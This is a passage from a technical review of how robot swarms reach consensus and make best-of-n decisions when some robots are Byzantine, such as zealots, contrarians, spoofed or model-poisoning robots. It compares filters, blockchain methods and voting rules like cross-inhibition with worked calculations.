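Here λₜ is a weight that falls towards zero as evidence accumulates (it is unrelated to the λ₂ above). The more slowly it falls, the closer the robots get to the value they would have reached without an attacker, but the longer they take to agree. Ballotta and colleagues proved that the honest robots agree if they could do so without the attackers and if the scores are right on average. They tested the method on simulated columns of vehicles, some of them spoofed.

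The proof also requires that a hostile robot cannot manipulate its own score. This is plausible for a transmitter that fakes its position or poses as several robots, but it is less clear what a radio signal would reveal about a captured robot that sends false values from its true position under its own identity.

### Three methods on the tile-counting task

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, tested linear consensus and W-MSR in a swarm whose robots were not programmed to stay together. Twenty simulated robots wandered over a floor two metres square, with 400 black and white tiles, and had to estimate the proportion of white tiles. Their radios reached 50 centimetres. A robot was in contact with 2.4 others on average, and the swarm was almost always split into several clusters.

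Each robot counted tiles for 45 seconds, then averaged its new reading with the latest estimates from the robots it had met. Under W-MSR, with F = 2, the robot discarded outliers before averaging. The third method used a smart contract, a program that the robots ran jointly on a shared, tamper-resistant record. The contract collected readings in batches of twenty and, after the first batch, averaged in only those within 0.2 of its current estimate.

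In the main experiment, 75 per cent of the tiles were white and between zero and seven Byzantine robots always reported 0, the furthest possible value from the truth. Strobel and colleagues ran each condition forty times for 1,000 seconds. In an earlier test without Byzantine robots, all three methods had a mean error below 0.08.

With linear consensus, a single Byzantine robot typically increased the honest robots' error by more than 0.10. This is serious, but much less than the error of 0.75 that would result if they had all converged on 0. The error is smaller because these robots add a fresh reading every 45 seconds, whereas the textbook protocol uses only the first. In a rough calculation where a robot hears from three others at each update, and one in nineteen of the robots it could meet always reports 0, the honest estimates settle near 0.65, about 0.10 below the true value.

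W-MSR tolerated a few Byzantine robots, but its error rose quickly when there were more than three. The sparse network hurt W-MSR because, with F = 2, a robot that has heard from only two others discards both values unless they match its own. The smart contract's error changed little, even with seven Byzantine robots.

However, the way Strobel and colleagues measured error favours the smart contract. They picked one robot at random at the end of each run, reasoning that a real operator might recover only one and would not know whether it was honest. With seven Byzantine robots, the averaging methods have a 35 per cent chance of yielding a robot that reports 0, which alone adds about 0.26 to the mean error, no matter how well the honest robots have done. Under the smart contract, even a Byzantine robot carries the shared record with the common estimate. This helps an operator who recovers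 a single robot, but it is not evidence that the honest robots made a better decision. The figure of 0.10 for linear consensus avoids this problem because it counts only honest robots.

In another experiment, a run ended only when all the robots, including the Byzantine ones, had agreed. With a robot fixed at 0, the two averaging methods can meet this condition only if every other robot moves to 0, so the runs with Byzantine robots used only the smart contract. The swarm always reached agreement in these runs, but with seven Byzantine robots the mean error was about 0.2.

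The filter's starting point probably explains much of this error. The contract has no estimate to compare the first batch with, so it accepts every reading. If each robot contributes one reading, seven zeros among twenty bring the first estimate down to about 0.49. The contract then rejects zeros as too far from the estimate, but it also rejects a typical honest reading of 0.75. It accepts only the lower honest readings at first, so the estimate rises gradually.

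Strobel and colleagues also grouped all the black tiles on one side of the floor, so that honest robots sometimes reported 0 or 1. Linear consensus did best when no Byzantine robots were present, because the other two methods mistook honest readings for false ones. W-MSR had an error of about 0.10 even without an attack. As the number of Byzantine robots grew, the smart contract again performed best. It adds delay, because a reading counts only once it is in the shared record. The record is secure only while no attacker has more computing power than the rest of the swarm.

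All the Byzantine robots in these experiments reported 0. A robot that reported 0.6 would have been harder for either filter to exclude but would have done less damage.

### Averaging what robots have learned

Robots can average whole models as well as single estimates. In federated learning, each robot trains a model on its own data and shares the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, but not the data. The group averages the weights into a shared model, which each robot then trains further. An earlier system, Flow-FL, used this method to teach a swarm to predict how robots move.

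Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it with a shared record in *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*. Fifteen simulated robots each trained a model with 2,848 weights every 100 seconds. Once seven had submitted models, the system averaged them, giving more influence to models trained on more data. When all the robots were honest, the prediction error fell steadily. When one robot sent random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, the shared model never converged. Like the robot in the depot example, this one influenced the average without being influenced by it, though the values it sent were random rather than constant. Every batch that included its model added new noise, which the honest robots then had to train away.

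A simple filter stopped this attack by rejecting any model whose weights differed from those of the current shared model by more than 0.05 on average, about five times the usual difference. Random weights are easy to catch because a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 is on average at least 0.25 away from any fixed number. With up to seven robots sending random weights, the shared model still learned well, but it received fewer updates because the system had to wait for seven acceptable models and fewer robots were supplying them.

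The filter could not detect a robot that did no training and sent back the current shared model, because the difference is then zero and the model looks perfect. These robots diluted the honest contributions, and learning slowed as their number grew, but they did not corrupt what the swarm learned. In the terms used earlier, they delayed the decision rather than making it wrong.

Pacheco and colleagues therefore also ranked the models in each batch and took tokens from the robots whose models ranked lowest. Every robot needed tokens to take part. The method worked against up to three copying robots. With five or more, the copiers were likely to gain tokens, because they could form a majority in a batch of seven and so determine which models looked normal.

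A more sophisticated robot did even better without collecting any data. It calculated how much the shared model had changed in the last update and added random changes of similar size to the current weights. Robots using this method consistently earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were three or more of them. Pacheco and colleagues warn that such robots could build up a majority of the tokens and then manipulate the model together, though the simulations did not include this manipulation.

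## Choosing the best option when some robots vote dishonestly

Once the depot robots have estimated how dry each site is, they have to pick one. They can't average the sites' positions, because a point halfway between two dry sites may be under water. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017) formally defines this problem. A swarm of N robots faces n options, each with a quality above 0 and up to 1, and has made a decision once at least (1 − δ)N robots favour the same option. The designer sets δ well below one half. With δ = 0.2 the decision needs a quorum of 80 per cent, and with δ = 0 it needs every robot.

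Each option also has a cost, the average time a robot needs to sample its quality once. Robots do not measure this cost, but it still influences them, because they return sooner from a site that is easy to reach and can promote it more often. An attacker can exploit this by blocking the approach to the best site, which raises its cost.

### How better options gain support

Honeybee scouts dance longer for better nest sites. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, gave simulated robots a similar rule, which doesn't require any robot to compare two sites. Each robot visits the site it favours, estimates its quality, returns to a central nest and advertises the site for a time proportional to that estimate. It then copies the opinion of a random neighbour and leaves to survey the site it now favours.

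Suppose half the depot robots back site A, with an invented quality of 1, and half back site B, with an invented quality of 0.8. Backers of B advertise for 0.8 times as long, so A gets 1/1.8 of the messages. If every robot then copies a random message, A's average support rises to 55.6 per cent, and the next two rounds raise it to 61.0 and 66.1 per cent. The ratio of A's backers to B's grows by a quarter each round, so A has 83 per cent of the robots after seven rounds. This is positive feedback, in which an option with more support gains further support faster.

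Valentini and colleagues showed that an infinitely large swarm always chooses the better site, provided some robots favour it at the start. In small swarms, chance can override a difference in quality. With ten robots and site qualities of 1 and 0.875, the probability of choosing a site was close to its initial share of support. Larger swarms were more accurate, and noisy quality estimates made little difference, even when the two sites were almost equally good.

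Nothing in this method stops a hostile robot from advertising, at the highest rate, a site that it has never visited.

### Four update rules

Robots can also respond to the messages they hear in different ways. Canciani, Talamali and colleagues (2019), in *Keep calm and vote on*, compared four published rules:

- Under the **voter rule**, a robot picks one of the messages it has received at random and adopts the option in it.
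- Under the **majority rule**, it adopts the option that appears most often in its messages and breaks ties at random.
- Under **cross-inhibition**, it picks one message at random. If the message backs a different option from its own, the robot drops its own option and becomes uncommitted. Only an uncommitted robot adopts the option in a message.
- Under **k-unanimity**, it picks k messages at random and adopts their option if all k agree. Otherwise it ignores them.

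Definitions of k-unanimity vary a little between papers. *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, by Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, describes it in terms of k consecutive encounters with robots that favour the same option. Scheidler, Brutschy and colleagues originally designed the rule for finding the fastest of several actions, and tested it on robots choosing the shorter of two paths (*The k-unanimity rule for self-organized decision-making in swarms of robots*, 2016).

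The rules differ in how strongly they respond to a modest lead. If 60 per cent of messages are for A and 40 per cent for B, the chances for a single update are as follows.

| Rule | A backer of B | A backer of A |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | switches to A: 60% | switches to B: 40% |
| Majority of three messages | switches to A: 64.8% | switches to B: 35.2% |
| Cross-inhibition | becomes uncommitted: 60% | becomes uncommitted: 40% |
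| 3-unanimity | switches to A: 21.6% | switches to B: 6.4% |

The majority rule amplifies the lead slightly. The 3-unanimity rule amplifies it much more, since switches to A are over three times as likely as switches to B, but most of its updates change nothing.

### Contrarians, waverers and zealots

Canciani and colleagues programmed three kinds of malicious robot, one meant to delay the collective decision, one to deadlock it and one to make the swarm choose wrongly. All three send a message at every time step, whereas honest robots send messages at a rate that depends on the option's quality.

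A contrarian always backs the option least popular among its neighbours. This mainly slows the swarm down, because contrarians oppose whichever option is leading and don't consistently favour one. As A pulls ahead, they send messages supporting B, but if B then takes the lead, they turn against B.

A waverer keeps changing its stated option at random, ignoring its neighbours and surroundings. Canciani and colleagues, who call these robots "wishy-washy", found that they cause deadlock and that small numbers of them do considerably more harm when there are more options. This is probably because half of a waverer's messages back the best option by chance when there are two options, but only a sixth do when there are six.

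A zealot always promotes the same option and ignores all evidence. Zealots that coordinate on one inferior option form what Canciani and colleagues call a sect, and they mainly make the swarm choose wrongly. Zealots can also cause deadlock if they are too few to win or if they split into opposing camps.

### The zealot threshold

A simple calculation gives how many zealots a swarm can withstand when it uses the voter rule to choose between two options. Let A be the better option, with quality qA, and B the worse, with quality qB. Zealots for B make up a share z of the swarm and send messages at rate s, on the same scale as the qualities. Let a be the share of the whole swarm that backs A. The remaining honest robots, a share 1 − z − a, back B.

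If every robot is equally likely to hear from every other, the probability that a random message backs A is

pA = qA·a / [qA·a + qB·(1 − z − a) + s·z].

In each unit of time, honest robots move from B to A at the rate (1 − z − a)·pA and from A to B at the rate a·(1 − pA). Support for A stops changing when these are equal, which simplifies to (1 − z)·pA = a. One solution is a = 0, where A has no backers left for anyone to copy. For any other solution, dividing both sides by a gives

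(1 − z)·qA = qA·a + qB·(1 − z − a) + s·z,

and therefore

a = [(1 − z)(qA − qB) − s·z] / (qA − qB).

Option A keeps this share as long as the result is positive. Its support disappears once z reaches the zealot threshold, (qA − qB)/(qA − qB + s).

Suppose qA = 1, qB = 0.8 and s = 1, and zealots for B make up five per cent of the swarm. Support for A then settles at 0.95 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.70, below a quorum of 80 per cent. If zealots make up about 17 per cent of the swarm, A loses all its support. The table gives the same calculation for other values of qB, with qA, s and the quorum unchanged. Zealots count towards the quorum because honest robots cannot distinguish them from other backers of B.

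| Quality of B | A falls below the quorum above | B reaches the quorum at | A disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0% zealots | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% |

Between the first and second percentages, the swarm deadlocks. Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, found the same three outcomes when they solved similar equations numerically for a quorum of 70 per cent. Swarms decided correctly when zealots were few and the options clearly different, decided wrongly when zealots were many and the options similar, and reached no decision in between. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Antonic and colleagues count zealots as a percentage of the honest robots.

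Zealots can keep A from reaching a quorum however bad the rival option B is. Even if B's quality is close to 0, so that its honest backers hardly advertise it, the formula gives a = 1 − 2z. A therefore stays below an 80 per cent quorum if more than ten per cent of the swarm are zealots sending at the full rate.

Zealots do more harm by never changing their opinion than by sending extra messages. With s = 0.8, if they advertised B only as often as its honest backers do, they would still eliminate A once they made up 20 per cent of the swarm, instead of 17 per cent. Waverers do much less damage in the same model. With qualities of 1 and 0.8, if a tenth of the swarm were waverers sending at the full rate, support for A would settle at about 76 per cent, including the waverers backing it. The same number of zealots for B would reduce that support to 40 per cent.

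### Canciani and colleagues' experiments

Canciani and colleagues simulated swarms of 100 robots, of which up to 20 per cent were malicious. The robots chose between two, four or six sites. One site was the best, and the others were all equally good, with 0.4 to 1 times its quality. Honest robots began without knowing how many sites there were or where to find them. Each could remember one site, made noisy estimates of its quality, and told nearby robots only its location. A decision required 80 robots to agree within 10,000 time steps. None of the rules included a way to identify attackers, so the experiments measured how well each rule withstood them without one.

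The majority rule usually did better than the voter rule, which Canciani and colleagues attribute to its use of more information. Cross-inhibition also did better than switching directly to a new option, although it requires no more information or computation. They therefore combined the majority rule and cross-inhibition into a fifth rule, under which a robot finds the most common option in its messages and then applies cross-inhibition to it. This rule performed best in most of the conditions tested.

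An example with six sites shows the effect of contrarians. The inferior sites have 0.8 times the quality of the best. Across 100 runs per condition, decisions took longer as the number of contrarians grew, and the longer decisions were less accurate. The hybrid rule performed best. 3-unanimity could not reach the quorum even without an attack. When support is evenly divided among six sites, three random messages agree only once in 36 times, compared with once in four for two sites, so robots hardly ever change their opinions.

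The zealot experiment had four sites, and the inferior ones had 0.4 times the quality of the best. Five zealots all promoted the same inferior site. In 100 runs for each rule, they were enough to make swarms choose an inferior site under most rules. The majority rule and the hybrid withstood the attack best.

The preliminary tests on real robots were much narrower. Canciani and colleagues ran twenty experiments in which 50 Kilobots, which are small, cheap laboratory robots, chose between two virtual sites. They tested cross-inhibition and the hybrid rule, each without an attack and with five contrarians, and the results agreed with the simulations. This is some evidence that the findings about delay carry over to physical robots. The tests did not include zealots, which did the most serious damage in simulation, and twenty runs across four conditions are too few to measure small differences.

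### Why five zealots did more damage than the formula predicts

With qA = 1, qB = 0.4, s = 1 and five per cent zealots, the formula gives support for A of 0.95 − 0.05/0.6, or about 87 per cent, which is above the quorum. Bringing B up to 80 per cent would take 30 zealots rather than five. Using four sites instead of two should not change this in the long run, because inferior sites without zealots lose their supporters. Canciani and colleagues did not test the following explanations for the gap, which are inferences from the model and the experimental set-up.

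The most likely cause is the zealots' head start. They promote their site from the first step, while every honest robot starts uncommitted and has to find a site before it can promote one. Only some honest robots find the best site, A, so the zealots can recruit a large part of the swarm before A has many backers. The formula describes where the swarm eventually settles, but the run ends as soon as 80 robots agree, even if A would have overtaken B later.

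Chance adds to this early advantage. Suppose nearly the whole swarm already backs B when a single robot discovers A. In the well-mixed model, a backer of A recruits 2.2 robots on average before it is converted. A's support should therefore grow, but the probability that it dies out is 1/2.2, or about 45 per cent. With three independent discoverers, the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

Chance also favours the zealots' option, B, later on. If A loses its last backer, robots cannot recover it by copying each other, so one has to rediscover it, whereas B can never disappear because the zealots keep promoting it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes, summarising earlier work, that zealots on one side can eventually drive a group to consensus. But when the average pull towards A is strong, this could take far longer than any robot's batteries would last, so the opening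 phase probably matters more.

Two of the formula's assumptions may also fail. Robots with short-range radios do not hear from everyone equally, so zealots could win over a local cluster first. And if backers of the best site transmitted less often than the zealots, who transmitted at every step, s would be greater than 1. With s = 2, for example, five zealots would hold support for A at 78 per cent, just below the quorum.

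### When the options are equally good

Physicists had studied zealots earlier, in models of human opinion where neither option is better. In the basic voter model, a randomly chosen person repeatedly copies the opinion of a random neighbour, with a new person chosen each time. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, added one zealot to an infinite grid of voters. This zealot was less rigid than Canciani and colleagues' robots because it could still adopt its neighbours' opinions, although it also kept returning to its favoured opinion without their influence. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) concentrates on fully inflexible zealots but confirms that the term originally covered biased voters like Mobilia's.

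On a line or a flat grid, the zealot eventually converts every voter to its opinion. In three or more dimensions it does not, and its influence fades with distance. The difference arises because tracing a voter's opinion back through the neighbours it came from produces a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, this walk is certain to reach the zealot, but in three or more dimensions it may never do so.

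Although robots on the ground move in two dimensions, one zealot is not necessarily enough to capture a swarm, because its influence spreads extremely slowly on a flat grid. Mobilia's formula implies that a voter ten steps away, starting undecided on average, would need roughly 10²⁰ units of time to reach a 95 per cent chance of sharing the zealot's opinion.

Moving robots mix much faster than voters fixed to a grid. In a well-mixed swarm with equal options and equal sending rates, average support for A falls by a fraction z in each unit of time. A single zealot among 100 robots therefore halves that support about every 69 units. One stubborn robot among 100 pulled the average toward its own value at the same pace in the linear consensus protocol. Neither system has a mechanism that draws honest robots back toward their original positions.

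When zealots back both options, the group cannot reach agreement. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, analysed a group in which any voter could copy any other. On average, support for each option settles at its share of the zealots. If three zealots back A and one backs B, A averages 75 per cent support, whatever the honest robots thought at the start.

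Support keeps fluctuating around this average. With Z zealots on each side, the size of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/√Z and does not depend on the number of other voters. With one zealot on each side, every division of opinion is equally likely, so one option or the other has more than 80 per cent of the honest votes about 40 per cent of the time. This falls to about 21 per cent of the time with two zealots on each side, and to less than 1 per cent with eight. Sixteen zealots, eight on each side, could therefore deadlock a swarm of a thousand robots almost as effectively as a swarm of a hundred.

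An experiment with physical robots fits this prediction. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) describes a swarm of 100 robots using the voter rule, with two zealots for each of two options. The other 96 robots were undecided for most of the experiment, and any agreement they reached was highly unstable.

### What changes when one option is better

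A difference in quality steadily pulls the honest robots towards A, so zealots for B must exceed a threshold to overcome that pull. The threshold is a share of the swarm, which means larger swarms take more zealots to defeat. With qualities of 1 for A and 0.8 for B, eliminating A takes 17 zealots in a swarm of 100 and 167 in a swarm of 1,000. But when the options are equal, adding honest robots to a well-mixed swarm does not protect it.

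This protection works only if robots can measure quality. De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2021), in *Robot swarm democracy*, simulated 1,000 robots choosing between two sites, with a few zealots (1.25 per cent) for the better site and a varying number for the worse one. Informed robots advertised a site for a time proportional to its quality, while uninformed robots advertised every site for the same average time. When all the honest robots were uninformed and used the voter rule, the worse site needed only slightly more zealots than the better site to win, even if the better site was twice as good. When all were informed, the number of zealots needed rose steadily with the difference in quality. An attacker could therefore weaken a swarm's resistance by interfering with its sensors, without adding any zealots.

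The better option's quality must rise a lot to make up for zealots. In *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*, Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024) calculated an example for a rule slightly more error-prone than the voter rule. Without zealots, about 60 per cent of the group backed the better option, which had a quality of 1 compared with 0.9 for the worse one. When zealots for the worse option made up a fifth of the group, this support fell to about 10 per cent. Restoring it to 60 per cent would have required raising the better option's quality to about 2.08.

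Zealots' influence also depends on how many connections they have. Njougouo and colleagues also simulated 1,000 agents in a network where a few had many more connections than the rest, again with qualities of 1 and 0.9. Under the voter rule, the group always chose the better option without zealots and always chose the worse one with 150 zealots, even though these zealots had the fewest connections. In runs with at most sixteen zealots, support for the worse option generally rose with the number of connections each zealot had. A hostile robot might gain a similar advantage from a stronger radio or a place near the centre of the swarm.

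When the agents instead followed the majority of all their neighbours, poorly connected zealots did not change the outcome at any of the numbers tested. The majority rule was less dependable in De Masi and colleagues' simulations, where each robot consulted only a few neighbours. With few zealots for the worse site, the swarm could settle stably on either site. The majority rule amplifies whichever option is ahead, so if chance or an early burst of false messages gives the worse site a large enough lead, the honest robots can keep it ahead on their own.

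## Voting rules that limit the effect of dishonest robots

Some defences leave dishonest robots in the swarm and change only how honest robots respond to messages. Robots that use these voting rules can be very simple and remember only their current opinion, whereas robots that expel liars must recognise one another and keep evidence of past behaviour. The rules usually make the swarm slower, less accurate or less able to change its decision later.

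### Passing through an undecided state

Under the voter rule, one message for B converts a backer of A. Under cross-inhibition, the first message for B makes the robot undecided, and a second is needed to convert it. The robot sends no messages while it is undecided. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of messages are for B. The chance that one message converts a backer of A is 1 in 20, but the chance that two in a row are for B is 1 in 400. If half the messages were for B, the chances would be 1 in 2 and 1 in 4. The extra step therefore holds back a minority far more than a majority, so a lead tends to grow.

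Reina and colleagues, in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, analysed a swarm with equal numbers of zealots for two equally good options, which deadlocks the voter rule. Let x and y be the shares of the swarm made up of honest backers of each option, u the undecided share, and z the share of zealots on each side. Then

dx/dt = u(x + z) − x(y + z)

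dy/dt = u(y + z) − y(x + z).

In each line, the first term counts undecided robots that join the option, and the second counts backers who become undecided after hearing from the other side. Subtracting one line from the other gives the change in the lead:

d(x − y)/dt = (u − z)(x − y).

The lead grows as long as undecided robots outnumber the zealots on one side. For the voter rule, the same subtraction gives −2z(x − y), so any lead shrinks. When the honest robots are evenly divided under cross-inhibition, a third of them are undecided, so u is (1 − 2z)/3. This is greater than z as long as z is below 0.2, so the swarm can break a tie until the zealots on the two sides together make up 40 per cent of it.

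Reina and colleagues tested this on 100 Kilobots that started evenly divided between two options and exchanged messages every 30 seconds. With twenty zealots, ten for each option, the 80 honest robots could not agree within an hour under the voter rule. Under cross-inhibition, they soon agreed and stayed in agreement. With thirty zealots, the swarm often reached a large majority but switched between the options more than once in an hour. The equations predict a stable majority even with thirty zealots, but they describe an infinitely large swarm, which has no random fluctuations.

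A stable majority may still be too small to count as a decision. With twenty zealots, the equations predict that support for the leading option, including its own zealots, will be 78.5 per cent, just below a quorum of 80 per cent.

### Zealots who all back the worse option

An attacker who wants a wrong decision would have all the zealots support the same option. The table compares the two rules using the earlier invented example, in which A has quality 1, B has quality 0.8, and zealots send at the full rate. It gives the long-run support for A in a large, well-mixed swarm where A starts well ahead.

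| Zealots for B | Support for A under the voter rule | Support for A under cross-inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 89% |
| 10% | 40% | 77% |
| 15% | 10% | 0% |

Cross-inhibition keeps support for option A above an 80 per cent quorum until zealots make up about 8.9 per cent of the swarm, compared with 3.3 per cent under the voter rule. But it fails more abruptly, with support for A dropping from more than half the swarm to zero when the share of zealots passes 14.9 per cent.

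The early stages also matter more under cross-inhibition. Without zealots, the tipping point in this example has 26 per cent of the robots backing A and 41 per cent backing B, so A can win from behind. If zealots for B make up 10 per cent of the swarm, the tipping point moves to 36 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B among the honest robots, so A must already be ahead to win. Zealots could therefore lock in the wrong choice by promoting B before honest robots have found A.

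Under the voter rule, a few remaining backers of A could still win the swarm back if zealots stayed below about 17 per cent. Reina and colleagues found a similar difference when they started simulated swarms with a consensus on the worse option. The voter rule soon overturned that consensus, while cross-inhibition rarely did so in a reasonable time when the options were similar and there were few zealots. Reina and colleagues argue that the swarm loses little by choosing the second-best of two similar options. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker can pick a much worse site, and cross-inhibition stabilises bad choices as well as good ones.

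### Misleading information from several sources

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for zealots, messages altered in transit, and honest robots that sometimes follow their own sensors instead of their neighbours. In all three cases, a robot bases some fraction η of its updates on information that does not reflect the other robots' opinions.

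With direct copying, as in the voter rule, the swarm reached a stable majority for the better option only when η was very small. The limit was about 0.05 when the worse option had 92 per cent of the better one's quality, and about 0.1 when it had 82 per cent. Bias in the outside information made this worse. When three quarters of that information favoured the worse option, and the worse option had 92 per cent of the better one's quality, the swarm split evenly even if only one update in twenty used outside information.

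Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority up to η of about 0.4 when conflicting outside information made a robot undecided, but only up to about 0.17 when it made the robot switch at once. The two versions differ only in whether outside information can bypass the undecided step, so this is good evidence that the step provides much of the protection. However, the majority was not always for the better option.

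Cross-inhibition was also faster than copying in most conditions, and its speed hardly changed as the swarm grew, whereas copying became slower. Larger swarms using cross-inhibition chose the worse option less often, because chance was less likely to give that option an early lead. With more than two options, less outside information was enough to deadlock the swarm.

Zakir and colleagues tested some of these predictions in 24 runs with 50 Kilobots on a floor of coloured tiles, and the results followed the same trends. The outside information came from the tiles under the robots, not from an attacker. Zealots have the same average effect in the equations as this information, but they could gather in one part of the floor and win over the robots there. Zakir and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not capture such differences in small or unevenly mixed swarms.

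### The third truth state

Crosscombe, in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, arrived at almost the same rule from logic. A robot's belief is 1 if it considers A the best option, 0 if it considers B the best, and ½ if it is undecided. When a robot with belief 1 reads a message from one with belief 0, or the reverse, it adopts ½. An undecided robot adopts the sender's belief if that belief is 0 or 1. Unlike under cross-inhibition, undecided robots keep broadcasting, but their messages change nobody's belief.

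Crosscombe compared this rule with the voter rule on 400 Kilobots, with qualities of 9 for A and 7 for B. In some runs, a tenth of the robots malfunctioned by choosing their beliefs at random. Each condition had ten runs, each lasting 1,000 iterations, or about four minutes.

| Measure | Voter rule | Third truth state |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations to settle, no faulty robots | about 240 | about 800 |
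| Iterations to settle, 10% faulty | about 120 | about 700 |
| Functioning robots choosing A at the end, 10% faulty | 86.5% | 99.7% |

At four iterations a second, the swarm with faulty robots took nearly three minutes to settle instead of half a minute. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reanalyses ten Kilobot runs with the three-valued rule and also finds that agreement built up over many hundreds of iterations. However, it describes the swarm as 100 robots choosing between identical sites, which does not match Crosscombe's description.

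It is unclear whether the faulty robots in the three-valued swarm could choose "undecided" as well as A or B. According to the thesis, they could, which would make a third of their choices harmless. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017), a short account by Crosscombe, mentions only random choices between A and B. The difference probably matters little, because a calculation for a well-mixed swarm gives at least 97 per cent support for A in either case, compared with about 85 per cent under the voter rule.

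More importantly, these robots behaved like waverers, which partly cancel one another out. In simulations, the rule with a third truth state still outperformed the voter rule when half the swarm was faulty, with an average belief of 0.83 compared with 0.67. With five options, though, it did worse than the voter rule when about 15 per cent of the robots or fewer were faulty. Crosscombe did not test robots that always promoted one option or deliberately promoted the wrong one, and he recommends studying both. Because his rule closely resembles cross-inhibition, zealots that gain an early lead would probably be dangerous here too.

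### Reluctance that adapts to the messages

To resist altered messages, Primiero and colleagues kept direct switching but gave each robot a probability of changing its current information. The robot adjusted that probability as new messages contradicted or supported what it held. In an invented example, a robot starts with a probability of one half and halves it after every supporting message. After three such messages, a contradictory one would have a one in sixteen chance of changing the robot's opinion.

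With a baseline method, adversaries made it harder for the swarm to reach consensus on the majority opinion. The adaptive rule was highly effective in several of the conditions tested. The robots' probability of changing opinion also tended to fall towards zero. This makes them hard to mislead, but also hard to correct if the majority was wrong from the start or becomes wrong later.

### Defenders that stand still

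Prasetyo, De Masi and colleagues (2021), in *A bio-inspired spatial defence strategy for collective decision making in self-organized swarms*, studied attackers that, unlike Primiero and colleagues' adversaries, advertise for longer than the honest robots do.

The defence imitates stingless bees, which use sticky resin to trap intruders. Robots that back the defenders' option, blue, stand still, while robots that back the attackers' option, red, wander. When a red robot switches to blue, it stops. Clusters of blue robots form, and a red robot that enters one is likely to be outnumbered.

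In the simulations, half the robots started with each opinion, and red robots advertised for between one and ten times as long as blue ones. Under the voter rule, standing still made blue win whenever both sides advertised for equally long, but the defence failed when red advertised for at least 2.5 times as long, the smallest advantage tested. The results do not show whether it would work against a smaller advantage.

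The majority rule worked much better, because a lone red robot cannot easily outvote a cluster. In swarms of 100 robots, with 100 runs for each condition, blue's chances fell to 50% at an advertising ratio of about 5 when robots voted in groups of three, and at about 7.5 when they voted in groups of five. With groups of seven, blue's chances were still above 50% at a ratio of 7.5.

Larger swarms did worse, especially with small voting groups. Prasetyo and colleagues put up to 1,000 robots into an arena of the same size, and they attribute the result to crowding, which could let red robots get into the blue clusters and change the local majority. If this explanation is right, a large swarm with more room might do as well as a small one. But small swarms took much longer to agree, because a robot often had too few neighbours to hold a vote.

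Prasetyo and colleagues also ran the defence five times on 20 Kilobots in an arena 50 centimetres square. Ten robots started with the opinion red and ten with blue, red was advertised for twice as long as blue, and the robots voted in groups of five. The whole swarm converged on blue in just under 14 minutes on average.

This attack is rather mild because red robots follow the same voting rule as the others and change sides when they lose a vote, which zealots never do. The robots must also know beforehand which option to defend by standing still, but if they knew which depot site was best, they would have little need to vote. A robot that stands still also cannot survey sites or carry crates. Prasetyo and colleagues suggest patrolling and surveillance as uses, where holding a position may be part of the job.

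### Mixing simple and careful voters

The majority rule protects against a minority of false messages because each robot counts several messages before it acts. If 30 per cent of messages are for B, a robot that copies one at random picks B 30 per cent of the time, while a robot that reads eight finds a majority for B only about 6 per cent of the time. But the second robot has to process eight times as many messages at each step.

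Antonic and colleagues calculated whether every robot needs to do this. They modelled large, well-mixed swarms in which some robots used the voter rule and the rest read eight messages and followed the majority. They scored each outcome by its regret, which is 0 for choosing the better option, the difference in quality between the options for choosing the worse one, and 1 for a deadlock. They averaged the regret over many combinations of option quality and zealot numbers.

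With direct switching, a fifth of the robots could use the voter rule without increasing regret when all the zealots backed the worse option, and 15 per cent could when some zealots backed each option. The swarm with a fifth of its robots using the voter rule reads an average of 6.6 messages per robot at each step instead of 8. Adding majority-rule robots to a swarm of mostly voter-rule robots reduced regret two to four times as much per extra message as adding them to a more evenly mixed swarm.

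The undecided state did not always help. With voter-rule robots, cross-inhibition avoided many of the deadlocks that zealots caused under direct switching. With majority-rule robots, direct switching had lower regret and required less messaging. This seems to conflict with Canciani and colleagues' finding that combining the majority rule with cross-inhibition performed best in most of their tests. Differences in set-up could explain this. Canciani and colleagues' robots started uncommitted and often had more than two sites to choose from, while Antonic and colleagues solved equations for two options with equal initial support. Designers therefore cannot assume that two protective rules will work better together than either does alone.

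### When stubborn robots are useful

Stubborn robots, which ignore their neighbours, can also help a swarm adapt, although this report has so far treated them as a threat. Suppose the depot swarm has settled on site B, and the water then recedes from site A, making A the better site. If no robot still backs A, robots that only copy one another cannot return to it. A few stubborn robots that keep promoting A would give the others a chance to notice the change. Prasetyo and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2020 in which a limited number of stubborn robots enabled a swarm to adapt in this way.

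The number of stubborn robots needed to move a swarm to the better site depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose site A now has a quality of 1 and site B 0.8, and all the honest robots still back B. The designer has included equal numbers of stubborn robots for each site because nobody knew which would turn out better. They advertise in proportion to quality. According to Reina and colleagues' equations, a swarm of 100 using the voter rule needs only one stubborn robot per site to move to A, whose support settles at about 95 per cent.

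Cross-inhibition makes majorities stable, which stops zealots from breaking up a good one but also keeps an outdated one in place. The outdated majority for B remains stable until stubborn robots make up about 23 per cent of the swarm. Support for A then settles at only about 79 per cent, because so many robots are permanently committed to B. Chance could tip a small swarm below that 23 per cent share, but it might take a long time.

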